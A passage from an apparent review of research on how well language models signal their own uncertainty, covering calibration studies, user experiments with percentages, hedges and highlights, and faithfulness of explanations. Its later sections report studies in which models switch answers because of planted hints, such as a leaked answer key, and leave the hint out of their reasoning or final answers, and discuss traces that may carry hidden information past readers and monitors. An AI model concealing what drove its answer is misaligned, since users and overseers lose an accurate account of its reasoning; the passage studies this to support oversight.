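Medicine has the clearest evidence that confidence scores get worse on specialist questions. Using token probabilities from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, She and colleagues measured ROC areas of 0.78 on US licensing-exam questions, 0.89 on a broader set of health and biology questions, and 0.51 on MedXpertQA, a set of specialist questions with ten options each. They describe the two higher figures as good calibration, but ROC area measures discrimination, which is how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

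That model got only 15% of the specialist questions right, when guessing would get 10%. Many of its right answers may have been lucky guesses, which no confidence score could identify. The researchers also asked five newer models to state their confidence on 200 questions from each set. These models got many more specialist questions right, so they are a fairer test.

| Model | Licensing exam: answers right | Licensing exam: ROC area | Specialist: answers right | Specialist: ROC area |
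|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 94.5% | 0.87 | 57.5% | 0.61 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.0% | 0.84 | 45.0% | 0.54 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 87.0% | 0.82 | 31.0% | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.0% | 0.54 | 41.0% | 0.41 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 91.0% | 0.46 | 30.5% | 0.49 |

For three of the models, stated confidence worked well on the licensing exam and much less well on specialist questions. For the other two, it was close to useless on both. The licensing-exam figures are imprecise because they rest on far fewer mistakes than the specialist figures. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, got only eight exam questions wrong. A hospital that tested a confidence score on exam questions could therefore conclude that it worked, and then find it failed on difficult cases.

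Larger models and models adapted for medicine are not reliably better calibrated. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that open models answering questions about medical images were consistently overconfident, and that larger versions were no better. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), a small model adapted for medicine was less well calibrated than its general-purpose counterpart, particularly at high confidence. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) found that even when small models were trained to state their confidence on medical images, their scores did not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones on questions that required several steps of clinical reasoning.

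Models can differ in how closely their confidence matches their accuracy on the same questions. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked models 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. When GPT-5.6 Sol had only the relevant documents, it stated at least 90% confidence on every answer and averaged 98.5%, but 83% of the answers were right. Claude Fable 5's confidence was much closer to its accuracy. Its answers at 90% or above averaged 94.5% confidence, and 95% of them were right. But it also gave 20 answers confidence in the 80s, and only 13 of those were right. Sánchez, who works for an AI company, later found that the automatic grader had rejected some correct answers because of their format, so the true gaps may be smaller.

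Two models can also differ widely within one academic field. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) measured ECE for three models trained to judge research, and in management it ranged from 0.10 to 0.36. GPT-5.5, without that training and with its reasoning switched off, averaged 0.63 across fields, so its confidence typically differed from its accuracy by more than 60 percentage points. On *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test that penalises wrong guesses in six areas including law and health, models from three different developers led in different areas.

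### Reasoning models

Reasoning before answering seems to make stated confidence more accurate, at least when a question's difficulty is easy to see. On the life-expectancy test, the reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the chat models. Their guesses were only slightly better, so accuracy explains little of the difference. But the wording of each question made its difficulty obvious, since a one-year margin is harder to meet than a 20-year one. Specialist questions can be hard without looking hard, for example when a rare disease resembles a common one.

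More reasoning does not always improve a model's confidence scores. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort on 200 questions, such as spatial puzzles and calculations. The Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high effort. Part of the improvement at standard effort may have come from more right answers.

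Results for open reasoning models are weaker on professional questions. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?*, collected nearly 350,000 reasoning traces from six models on clinical, financial, legal, mathematical and general questions. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.279, the worst of the methods they tested, and a ROC area of 0.603. A classifier that read the whole trace as text had the best area, 0.672. A version that also used the trace's structure had the best ECE, 0.148, and an area of 0.670. The researchers describe a trade-off between calibration and discrimination, but that version was nearly the best at both. Even the best method would rank a right answer below a wrong one about a third of the time. One set of medical questions was especially difficult, and accuracy on it hardly rose with confidence.

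The most capable models have improved on very hard academic questions, though unevenly. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* contains 2,500 questions written by experts in dozens of subjects. Its calibration error squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so large gaps count for more and the figures are not comparable with ECE. When the exam appeared in early 2025, models had errors above 80 points and got fewer than 10% of the questions right. These results were poor partly because contributors had to submit questions that the models of the time got wrong. By November 2026, the top model got 55% right with an error of 39 points. The next two each got about 46% right, but one had an error of 20 points and the other 51, so equally accurate models can differ greatly in how misleading their confidence scores are.

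### Teaching a model to estimate its own errors

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues made an influential attempt to train better scores. They had small open models, versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral, answer about 20,000 questions from 16 public collections, and marked each answer. They then added a small set of adjustable weights to each model and trained only those. The adjusted model received a question and a proposed answer, and chose between "i" for incorrect and "ii" for correct. The probability it gave to "ii" became the confidence score.

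Training could distort the model, so the researchers penalised changes that moved its predictions far from the original model's. The penalty lowered the ECE from 0.30 to 0.11 but barely changed the ROC area, which rose from 0.70 to 0.72, so it mostly improved calibration. About 1,000 graded answers worked almost as well as 20,000. Probes, which left the model unchanged, did reasonably well on multiple-choice questions but fell behind on free-text answers.

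The scores carried over to some new subjects. The training questions included almost no social science, yet the scores worked about as well there as in other areas. Programming was a harder test, because the training data contained none. On 62 easy programming problems, the trained score for Mistral 7B had a ROC area of 0.85, compared with 0.66 for the true-or-false method, and its ECE fell from 0.70 to 0.21. For the chat version of the same model, the ROC area rose from 0.47 to 0.70, but the ECE worsened slightly, from 0.53 to 0.56. The ranking of answers transferred better than the percentages did, so a user who sees only a percentage would not benefit much.

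The researchers tested whether the models had learned to judge answers or only to recognise topics where answers are often wrong. They replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original marks, so that only the questions could predict the marks. The resulting score did about as well as a probe but clearly worse than the full method, so recognising difficult questions explains only part of the result. Mistral also predicted LLaMA-2's mistakes better than LLaMA-2 did, which suggests that a strong model can score another model's answers.

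The paper included a user test with 181 people recruited online, about 20 for each version of the interface. Each participant answered 60 multiple-choice questions. Some worked without a model, some saw only a model's answer, and others also saw a confidence score. With the trained scores, people agreed with the model more often when its confidence was high. With randomly generated scores, they mostly ignored the number. Although people responded to the trained scores, average accuracy was about the same in each case, and the main gains were among the weakest participants.

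Kapoor and colleagues call the test preliminary. Participants learned after every question whether they had been right, so they could work out how reliable the model was without a confidence score. Someone at home asking a model about a headache gets no such feedback. Many questions were also too hard for non-experts, so the largest difference was between having a model's help and having none. The test showed confidence only as numbers, which people do not always interpret well.

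Later work has extended the approach. Khanmohammadi and colleagues built classifiers for long reasoning traces and for questions from several professions, neither of which the 2024 paper covered. Fedorova and colleagues address confidence errors that cancel out within a topic. Their method, multicalibration, starts from any existing confidence score and groups answers by topic and by features of the reasoning trace, such as whether it contains expressions of doubt. It finds the group and confidence level where correction would help most, replaces the score there with the share of answers that were right, and repeats until only small gaps between scores and accuracy remain. The trace does not have to accurately describe how the model reached its answer, as long as its features help predict mistakes.

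Adding the features of the trace lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15% on four question sets, compared with correcting by topic alone. The researchers tested one small model, Qwen3-8B, and did not compare their method directly with the one from 2024. Corrections worked best on the question set they came from, so a hospital that wants reliable confidence scores for answers about rare diseases would still need specialists to grade many such answers.

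## How people respond to percentages, labels and hedged wording

Most chatbots do not show a confidence score, even when the developer could compute one. Readers have to guess the model's confidence from the wording of its answers. Experiments have tested how well readers guess, and whether percentages, labels, cautious wording or highlighted text help.

### What readers infer from an ordinary answer

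Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' confidence in their answers with readers' confidence in those answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, an older Google model, answered multiple-choice questions in ten subjects, and GPT-4o answered short-answer trivia questions. The researchers based the models' confidence scores on token probabilities. They picked questions from across the range of scores, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

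Each participant read 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation but no score, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. In the first experiment, 122 people saw the explanations that the models wrote by default. Steyvers and colleagues computed the calibration error (ECE) and ROC area of people's estimates, as they did for the models' scores. The last column of each table comes from a second experiment, in which the explanations expressed different degrees of certainty.

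| Calibration error (ECE) | Model's score | Readers, default explanation | Readers, wording matched to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |

| Discrimination (ROC area) | Model's score | Readers, default explanation | Readers, wording matched to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
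| PaLM2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

The models' scores separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but readers of the default explanations did only slightly better than guessing. Their calibration was poor on the multiple-choice questions, mostly because they overestimated the models' accuracy. The calibration gap was small for the trivia questions. People who rated their own knowledge of a subject highly were no better at judging the answers.

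So the models had useful information about their own errors that did not reach the reader. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons but tested neither. Human raters tend to prefer detailed answers, so training on their preferences may teach models to write persuasively. Once a model has produced an answer, it may also continue with whatever text best fits that answer, usually an argument for it.

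### Longer explanations raise confidence

For the second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The explanations came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for the long explanations and 34 for the short ones. The third version gave only the answer and the statement of certainty, in about nine words.

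The 179 participants gave the lowest probabilities after "I am not sure" and the highest after "I am sure". They also gave higher probabilities when the explanation was longer, but the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their ROC area was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement. Both figures are low partly because each question appeared with all three levels of certainty, so the wording often misled people.

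A model that writes more may seem more reliable than an equally accurate one that writes less. Length can also distort experiments on explanations, because adding an explanation almost always makes the answer longer. If people then trust the answer more, they may be responding only to its length and not to the reasons it gives.

### Matching the wording to the score

Steyvers and colleagues used their existing data to simulate a model that wrote "I am not sure" only when its score was low. They kept only the judgements where the wording happened to match the score. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" counted as a match up to a score of 65%, "somewhat sure" from 65% to 75%, and "sure" above 75%.

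Matching closed about two thirds of the discrimination gap for GPT-3.5, half for GPT-4o and a third for PaLM2. It closed most of the calibration gap for GPT-3.5 and about half for PaLM2. With GPT-4o, readers were slightly better calibrated than the model.

These results are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers chose the cut-offs that worked best on the same judgements. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5, readers' ROC area was 0.649, still higher than with default explanations. A further experiment with 81 people and a different way of rewriting the explanations produced similar improvements.

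The opening phrase may not account for the whole effect, because the researchers had asked the models to explain why they were unsure, which also changed the reasons they gave. In one example about two colliding carts, GPT-3.5 wrote that it was not sure of answer A and then that the correct answer was D, although A was right. A reader would doubt that answer whatever phrase it began with.

Participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves after seeing the model's answer. Matched wording improved their estimates of when the model was right but did not make their own answers more accurate. Across these experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

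### Why better-calibrated trust may not improve decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found the same pattern before chatbots were common. Their 72 participants used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After making each prediction, participants chose whether to keep it or use a statistical model's prediction instead. Some also saw a well-calibrated confidence score, worded as the number of times out of ten that the model was right about similar people.

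Without the model's confidence score, participants switched to its prediction about equally often whatever its confidence. With the score, they switched much more often when it was above 80% and slightly less often when it was below 60%. Seeing the score made their trust better calibrated but did not make their final predictions more accurate. A smaller group of nine people saw a chart of how much each attribute had contributed to the prediction, which had no clear effect on their trust or accuracy.

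Participants predicted people's incomes correctly 65% of the time on their own, and the model did so 75% of the time. Incomes that were hard for the model to predict were also hard for participants, who were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence. Participants could tell from a low score that the model might be wrong, but they had no better prediction to replace it with. When the score was high, they usually agreed with the model already.

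An invented example shows when a score can help. A model answers 100 yes-or-no questions. It marks 50 answers as 90% likely to be right, and 45 of them are. It marks the other 50 as 60% likely, and 30 of them are.

| What the reader does with the 60% answers | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Accepts them all | 75 |
| Uses her own judgement, right 54% of the time | 72 |
| Uses specialist knowledge, right 70% of the time | 80 |
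| Looks them up, and is right 94% of the time | 92 |

The layperson in the second row uses the scores sensibly but would do better to ignore them. With only two options, a calibrated score for the model's preferred answer is never below 50%, so someone with no knowledge of the subject should always accept that answer. The score becomes useful when she can look answers up or ask an expert, because she can use it to choose which 50 to check.

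Good decisions also depend on how much harm a mistake could do. Suppose a chatbot reports 90% confidence that a headache is a migraine, and the score is perfectly calibrated. Staying at home could still be the wrong choice if the other 10% includes a bleed in the brain. The percentage doesn't measure how dangerous the alternatives are, and the patient may not know.

### "I'm not sure, but"

Cautious wording improved people's accuracy in one large experiment where they could look things up. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, half of them wrong. In two of the groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was first-person for one group (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonal for the other (such as "It's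 not clear, but it seems"). Participants could follow the links in the answer or search the internet.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers, no hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI answers, impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges raised accuracy by about nine percentage points. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. In an unplanned analysis, the researchers traced the improvement to people accepting fewer wrong answers, although people still accepted many.

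Kim and colleagues added hedges to right and wrong answers equally often, so the hedges gave no clue about which answers were wrong. People in the first-person group were about as accurate on hedged answers (75.7%) as on the others (73.6%). The most likely explanation is that the hedges made people more careful in general. They searched the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others.

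That caution helped because the AI was wrong half the time. The people without AI searched for nearly every question and did best. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, extra caution would have slowed participants down and perhaps led them to reject some right answers. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again, so a company might have a commercial reason to avoid them.

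Not every study has found a benefit. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier result in which hedging lowered people's confidence and acceptance without improving accuracy. Whether people can check the answer may explain part of the difference, since participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues could rely only on their own knowledge.

Wording also affects how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues measured how often people relied on trivia answers introduced by different phrases. People did so 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of the time after "I am certain it's". Even phrases with almost the same meaning had quite different effects, with 52% relying on the answer after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80% after "I'm pretty certain it's". The percentages are multiples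 of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so some of these differences may be chance. Even so, a developer who wants a phrase to stand for a 70% score would need to test it on users first.

### What people think "confidence" means

Percentages are less vague than words, but people disagree about what they measure. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them designs with confidence labels and percentages. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during their interview.

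How people interpret "85%" affects how they check the answer. Someone who takes it as the chance of being right should expect about one such answer in seven to be wrong. Someone who thinks it means 85% of the text is accurate may look for a small error in an answer that is wrong altogether. Someone who thinks the system has already verified the answer may not check it at all. Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because percentages seemed more exact, though some objected that nobody had explained how the system calculated them.

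In a survey of 1,000 US adults who used chatbots at least monthly, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot was not confident on health questions, 77% on legal questions and 59% on everyday ones. But asking a chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common ways of checking an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the sources.

### The experiment with 5,151 people

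Warren and colleagues then tested the indicators on 5,151 US chatbot users. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about houseplant care, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The wrong medical answer gave a starting dose five times too high.

Some screenshots had no indicator. The others had one of the following:

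- a small "high confidence" or "low confidence" label under the answer
- the same message in a separate chat bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons for the sources
- source icons plus a sentence expressing high or low confidence, such as that plant experts agree

Participants rated the answer and the chatbot on five-point scales, learned whether the answer was right, and then rated the chatbot again.

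People rated answers with a high-confidence indicator only slightly more accurate than answers with a low-confidence one (3.77 versus 3.62 out of 5). Even the answers marked low-confidence scored well above the middle of the scale. Right answers scored only 0.15 points higher than wrong ones, so people could barely tell them apart.

The next table gives the main differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

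| Comparison | Rating | d |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence label above percentage | Trust | 0.13 |
| Source icons above percentage | Trust | 0.16 |
| Source icons above confidence bubble | Overall impression | 0.20 |
| Sources with confidence wording above confidence bubble | Enough information to judge the answer | 0.14 |
| Gardening above medical | Trust | 0.25 |
| Mathematics above medical | Trust | 0.15 |
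| Right answer above wrong answer | Trust, before learning which it was | 0.08 |
| Right answer above wrong answer | Trust, after learning which it was | 1.94 |

No indicator reliably changed trust compared with showing none. Most interviewees had preferred percentages, but percentages received the lowest trust ratings. Lower trust is not necessarily a fault when half of the answers are wrong.

Warren and colleagues found that participants gave medical answers lower ratings whatever the confidence indicator, but the gap in perceived accuracy between high and low confidence did not differ reliably between topics. This does not clearly support their suggestion that the indicators worked less well on medical questions. People seem to have been warier of medical answers to begin with.

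The differences between indicators disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. This is to be expected, because a confidence indicator estimates something that participants then knew for certain. The result is therefore little evidence of whether indicators are useful beforehand, and people who ask a chatbot about a drug dose often have to act without getting that feedback. When they do get it, it probably influences them more than any label. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* reports a finding by Amy Rechkemmer and Ming Yin that a model's observed accuracy affects acceptance more than its stated confidence does.

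Trust fell by 1.42 points on average when the answer was wrong and rose by only 0.45 when it was right. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell more after high-confidence indicators (0.57 points) than after low-confidence ones (0.41). The researchers conclude that developers should err towards low confidence. That may help keep users' trust, but if a chatbot expresses doubt about most of its right answers, people could ignore those answers.

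The experiment probably understates what a good indicator could do. Each person saw one static screenshot and had no decision to make, so they had little reason to study the indicator. High and low confidence also appeared with both right and wrong answers, so nobody could learn that the indicator was worth following.

### Highlighting doubtful passages

A single score for a long answer doesn't show which part might be wrong. An answer about a drug, for example, might describe its purpose correctly but get the dose wrong. Developers can instead highlight the doubtful words or sentences, but they have to decide what counts as doubtful.

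In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested two ways of highlighting AI-suggested code with 30 programmers. One version highlighted the tokens to which the model had given the lowest probability. The other highlighted the tokens that a separate model predicted a programmer would edit. Highlighting the likely edits helped people finish faster and make more targeted changes, but highlighting the low-probability tokens did not help.

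A low token probability can reflect a choice of wording rather than an error, while predicted edits are closer to what a programmer wants to know. Programmers can also read and run the highlighted code, but a patient may have no way to check a highlighted dose.

Highlighting uncertain words had an unwelcome effect in a study of laypeople and medical questions. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no confidence information. The others saw a bar showing uncertainty for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or a red background behind the uncertain words.

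People who saw highlighted words agreed with the AI more often than people who saw no confidence information. The bar and the diagram did not increase agreement, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also did less checking outside the chatbot. None of the three displays reliably improved accuracy.

Villavicencio and colleagues used a different method to calculate each kind of score, so score quality may explain some of the differences. They also deliberately kept answers where the model was overconfident, as real models often are. Agreement may have been higher because people took unhighlighted words as verified. A wrong answer with only a few red words would then look mostly sound.

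Highlighting can also make people too cautious. Warren and colleagues note that when Bo and colleagues highlighted uncertain parts of answers, people accepted fewer wrong answers but rejected more right ones.

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make highlights more useful for long answers. Their system picks out a limited number of doubtful details and ranks them by how much they need checking. In a sentence about a lawyer's career, for example, it might treat the city and the name of the firm as separate details. For each detail, it describes what might be wrong and suggests a way to check it.

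The researchers compared U-Lens with a simpler display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. Eighteen students each used both displays on biographies, historical events or scientific topics. They could check five details per answer, for instance on Wikipedia.

| | U-Lens | Sentence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 22.3 minutes | 28.8 minutes |
| Checks spent on details that were correct, out of five | 0.13 | 1.75 |
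| Checked details judged correctly | 72.5% | 62.5% |

The ten-point difference in correct judgements could be due to chance, because there were so few participants. People also wasted fewer checks, which was a clearer benefit. They kept using their own judgement about how to check, and followed the system's main suggestion in 43 of 90 cases.

The drawback is that readers may overlook errors U-Lens does not mark. Six participants worried that they had read the answer in fragments or paid too little attention to the unmarked text. One said there was "no way" he would check an unmarked sentence. A person who trusts the highlights this much will catch only the errors that U-Lens marks, and the wasted-checks figure does not count the errors it leaves unmarked.

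### Explaining why the model is uncertain

U-Lens shows users what might be wrong with a detail. Other researchers have tested explanations of why the model is uncertain, such as a contradiction between two documents. In principle, these explanations give readers something to investigate, which a bare percentage does not.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis, includes an experiment on AI fact-checking. People without specialist training judged claims after seeing an AI verdict. With the verdict, they saw reasons for it, reasons for the model's uncertainty, or only a number for the uncertainty. They could also open the underlying evidence. Explaining the uncertainty had no measurable effect on participants' confidence.

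Despite that result, the explanations may still have been useful. A good explanation should raise confidence in right verdicts and lower it in wrong ones, and the two changes could cancel out in an average. A stronger finding from the same experiment, reported in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026), is that participants relied on the evidence whatever else they saw. They used it less often when they had a written explanation, but went back to it when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed.

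Specialists may get more from such explanations because they can compare them with their own doubts. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts looked at images of blood cells with a model's classifications and uncertainty scores. They agreed with 12 of the 30 wrong classifications. Half of those classifications had a low uncertainty score, so the score was often misleading. When the researchers added explanations of the uncertainty, four responses showed increased confidence, and in each case the expert said the explanation matched their reasons for doubt. A layperson would have no such reasons to compare with the explanation. Five experts are also too few to show whether the explanations improve decisions.

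### How the formats compare

For a reader who knows nothing about the field, each format provides different information.

| Format | What the reader learns | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | How likely the answer is to be right, if the score is calibrated and she reads it that way | Which part is doubtful, and how serious a mistake would be |
| High or low label | Whether the developer's cut-off puts the answer in the safer or riskier group | Where the cut-off lies, and how often answers in each group are wrong |
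| Hedged wording | That she should be careful, without having to interpret a number | How careful to be, since similar phrases can have very different effects |
| Highlighted text | Where to start checking | Whether the unmarked text is right, and often why the marked text is doubtful |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | What might be wrong, and sometimes what to look up | How likely the error is, unless a score comes with it |

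A percentage is more precise than a label or hedged wording, but it needs a short explanation of what it measures. "About 8 in 10 answers with this score are right" rules out most of the meanings the interviewees gave, although Warren and colleagues did not test that wording. The explanation also has to be true for the reader's own field, not only on average across fields.

Labels and hedges are easier to read than percentages, but they combine the model's score with a decision about how much risk is acceptable. A developer who labels every score above 70% "high confidence" is treating a 30% chance of error as tolerable. That might be reasonable for advice on watering a plant but much too lenient for a drug dose. A reader who sees only the label can't tell what cutoff the developer used.

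## What an explanation from a language model describes

A confidence indicator gives no reasons for an answer, so chatbots usually add some. If a chatbot writes "this is probably migraine, because your blind spot faded within an hour", most readers would assume the fading blind spot led the model to its answer. But the model generates the stated reasons the same way it generates any other text, and they may not match the computation that produced the answer. The conclusions a reader can draw from an explanation depend on how the system made it.

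### How systems make explanations

The simplest kind of explanation is a post-hoc justification, in which the model gives its answer and then writes reasons for it, perhaps because the user asked why. The reasons may be true and useful, but a model can often write equally fluent reasons for a different answer.

A model writes a reasoning trace before its answer, so the trace can affect the answer. Models often get more questions right when they write one. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways in which a trace can still misrepresent the computation. The model may have settled on an answer at the start and then written an argument for it. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens, while the words have little to do with that computation. Or the exact wording may carry information that a human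 reader can't see.

Users of commercial chatbots usually see a summary of the reasoning instead of the trace. Developers are reluctant to release raw traces because competitors could train models on them, and because traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. A summary can omit a doubt or mistake in the trace. Some raw traces are also hard to read. When OpenAI published extracts from the traces of misbehaving agents, it added "plain-language interpretations" beside them.

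Explanations that use heat maps or examples of similar past cases mostly accompany specialised classifiers, such as those for medical images. A heat map colours the parts of an image or text that most affected the output. One way to make it is to cover up each part in turn and measure how much the output changes. To find similar cases, the system searches its records for those whose internal representations are closest to that of the new case.

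Researchers have also begun to train models that translate another model's internal activity into English.

| Explanation | What the reader may infer | What she may not infer |
|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc justification | There is an argument for the answer, which she can judge on its merits | That argument led the model to the answer |
| Reasoning trace | The model wrote about these facts and options before it answered | The trace includes everything that affected the answer |
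| Reasoning summary | The trace covered roughly these topics | The trace contained no doubts or errors beyond those in the summary |
| Heat map | These parts of the input affected the output most, if the method is accurate | The model interpreted those parts correctly |
| Similar past cases | Cases that the system scored as similar had these outcomes | They are similar in the way that matters medically |
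| Text translated from internal activity | The model's internal state was broadly about this topic | Every detail is true, or this state caused the answer |

### Testing faithfulness with a hint

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what caused the answer. Researchers usually don't know the cause, so they plant one. Yanda Chen and colleagues did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), and Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models. It has four steps:

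1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option, since the hint probably caused the switch.
4. Check whether the reasoning trace acknowledges the hint.

Suppose the model first chose B, then switched to C after reading about the professor. If its reasoning trace derives C from the principles of chemistry and never mentions the professor, the trace leaves out the reason the model switched.

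Young reports that Chen and colleagues found that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Young's own study used 498 questions from two academic tests and recorded 10,276 such changes. Models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning traces in 69.7% of them, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate varied a lot with the type of hint, and larger models were not reliably more faithful.

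| Hint | Switches | Traces that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

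The professor hint is the closest to ordinary use. A patient might write that her sister, a nurse, thinks her headaches are migraines. The model could base its answer on the sister's view but give only clinical reasons, and the patient would take the answer for an independent second opinion.

These percentages depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. For the figures above, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning in the trace depended on the hint. Young also tried a method that first searched for key phrases and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. With that method, the overall rate was 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint was 97.3% instead of 53.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier result, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit and the judging was more lenient. A model's "faithfulness rate" therefore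 means little without the details of the test.

Young also searched for key phrases in the final answers, which are what users normally read. About 87.5% of traces contained such a phrase, but only 28.6% of final answers did, so a user who reads only the answer usually doesn't learn about the hint. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but it could also arise because a final answer is usually much shorter than a trace and leaves most of it out.

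Models also leave things out of their explanations when nobody has planted a hint. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined cases where models departed from a source document they were supposed to follow. In its traces, GPT-4o most often discussed the document's structure without mentioning the departure.

### Objections and other tests

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the hint test counts explanations as unfaithful when they may only be incomplete. Any short text must leave out most of what happens inside a large model. When they allowed models more computation, the hint appeared in the traces far more often, in up to 90% of cases in some settings. For some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. They argue only that omitting the hint doesn't prove a trace unfaithful, not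 that all traces are faithful. That is a fair point about the traces, but the patient with the sister needs to know the deciding reason, so an incomplete explanation could mislead her as badly as a false one.

To test for other problems, researchers can delete or corrupt steps in a trace. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need those steps. Researchers can also reword the trace without changing its apparent meaning. If the model then makes more mistakes, the exact wording carried hidden information. Davies and Bearman recommend using several tests because none detects every kind of unfaithfulness.

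*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes the more practical standard that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. For example, if a model attributes its diagnosis to a blind spot that faded within an hour, it should be less likely to give the same diagnosis when the blind spot lasts two days. The paper reports that models' explanations of their own answers help with such predictions. An explanation can therefore be informative about the model even if it leaves out a good deal.

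At the other extreme, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, showed that a trace can help a model even when its content is irrelevant to the problem. They trained small models to find routes through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training data included step-by-step records from A*, a standard search algorithm with exact rules, so a program could check every step of the models' own traces. The models often found a correct route after an invalid trace. Models trained on traces from different mazes performed about as well as those trained on matching traces, and better on unfamiliar types of maze. These were tiny models writing in a formal notation, so the result may not apply to a large model that reasons in English, but it does show that a correct answer doesn't prove the trace before it was sound.

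*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that a chain-of-thought trace is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy understanding of a model. The paper still supports using traces for communication and monitoring, with separate tests of whether they reflect how the model reached its answer.

### Traces from the newest models

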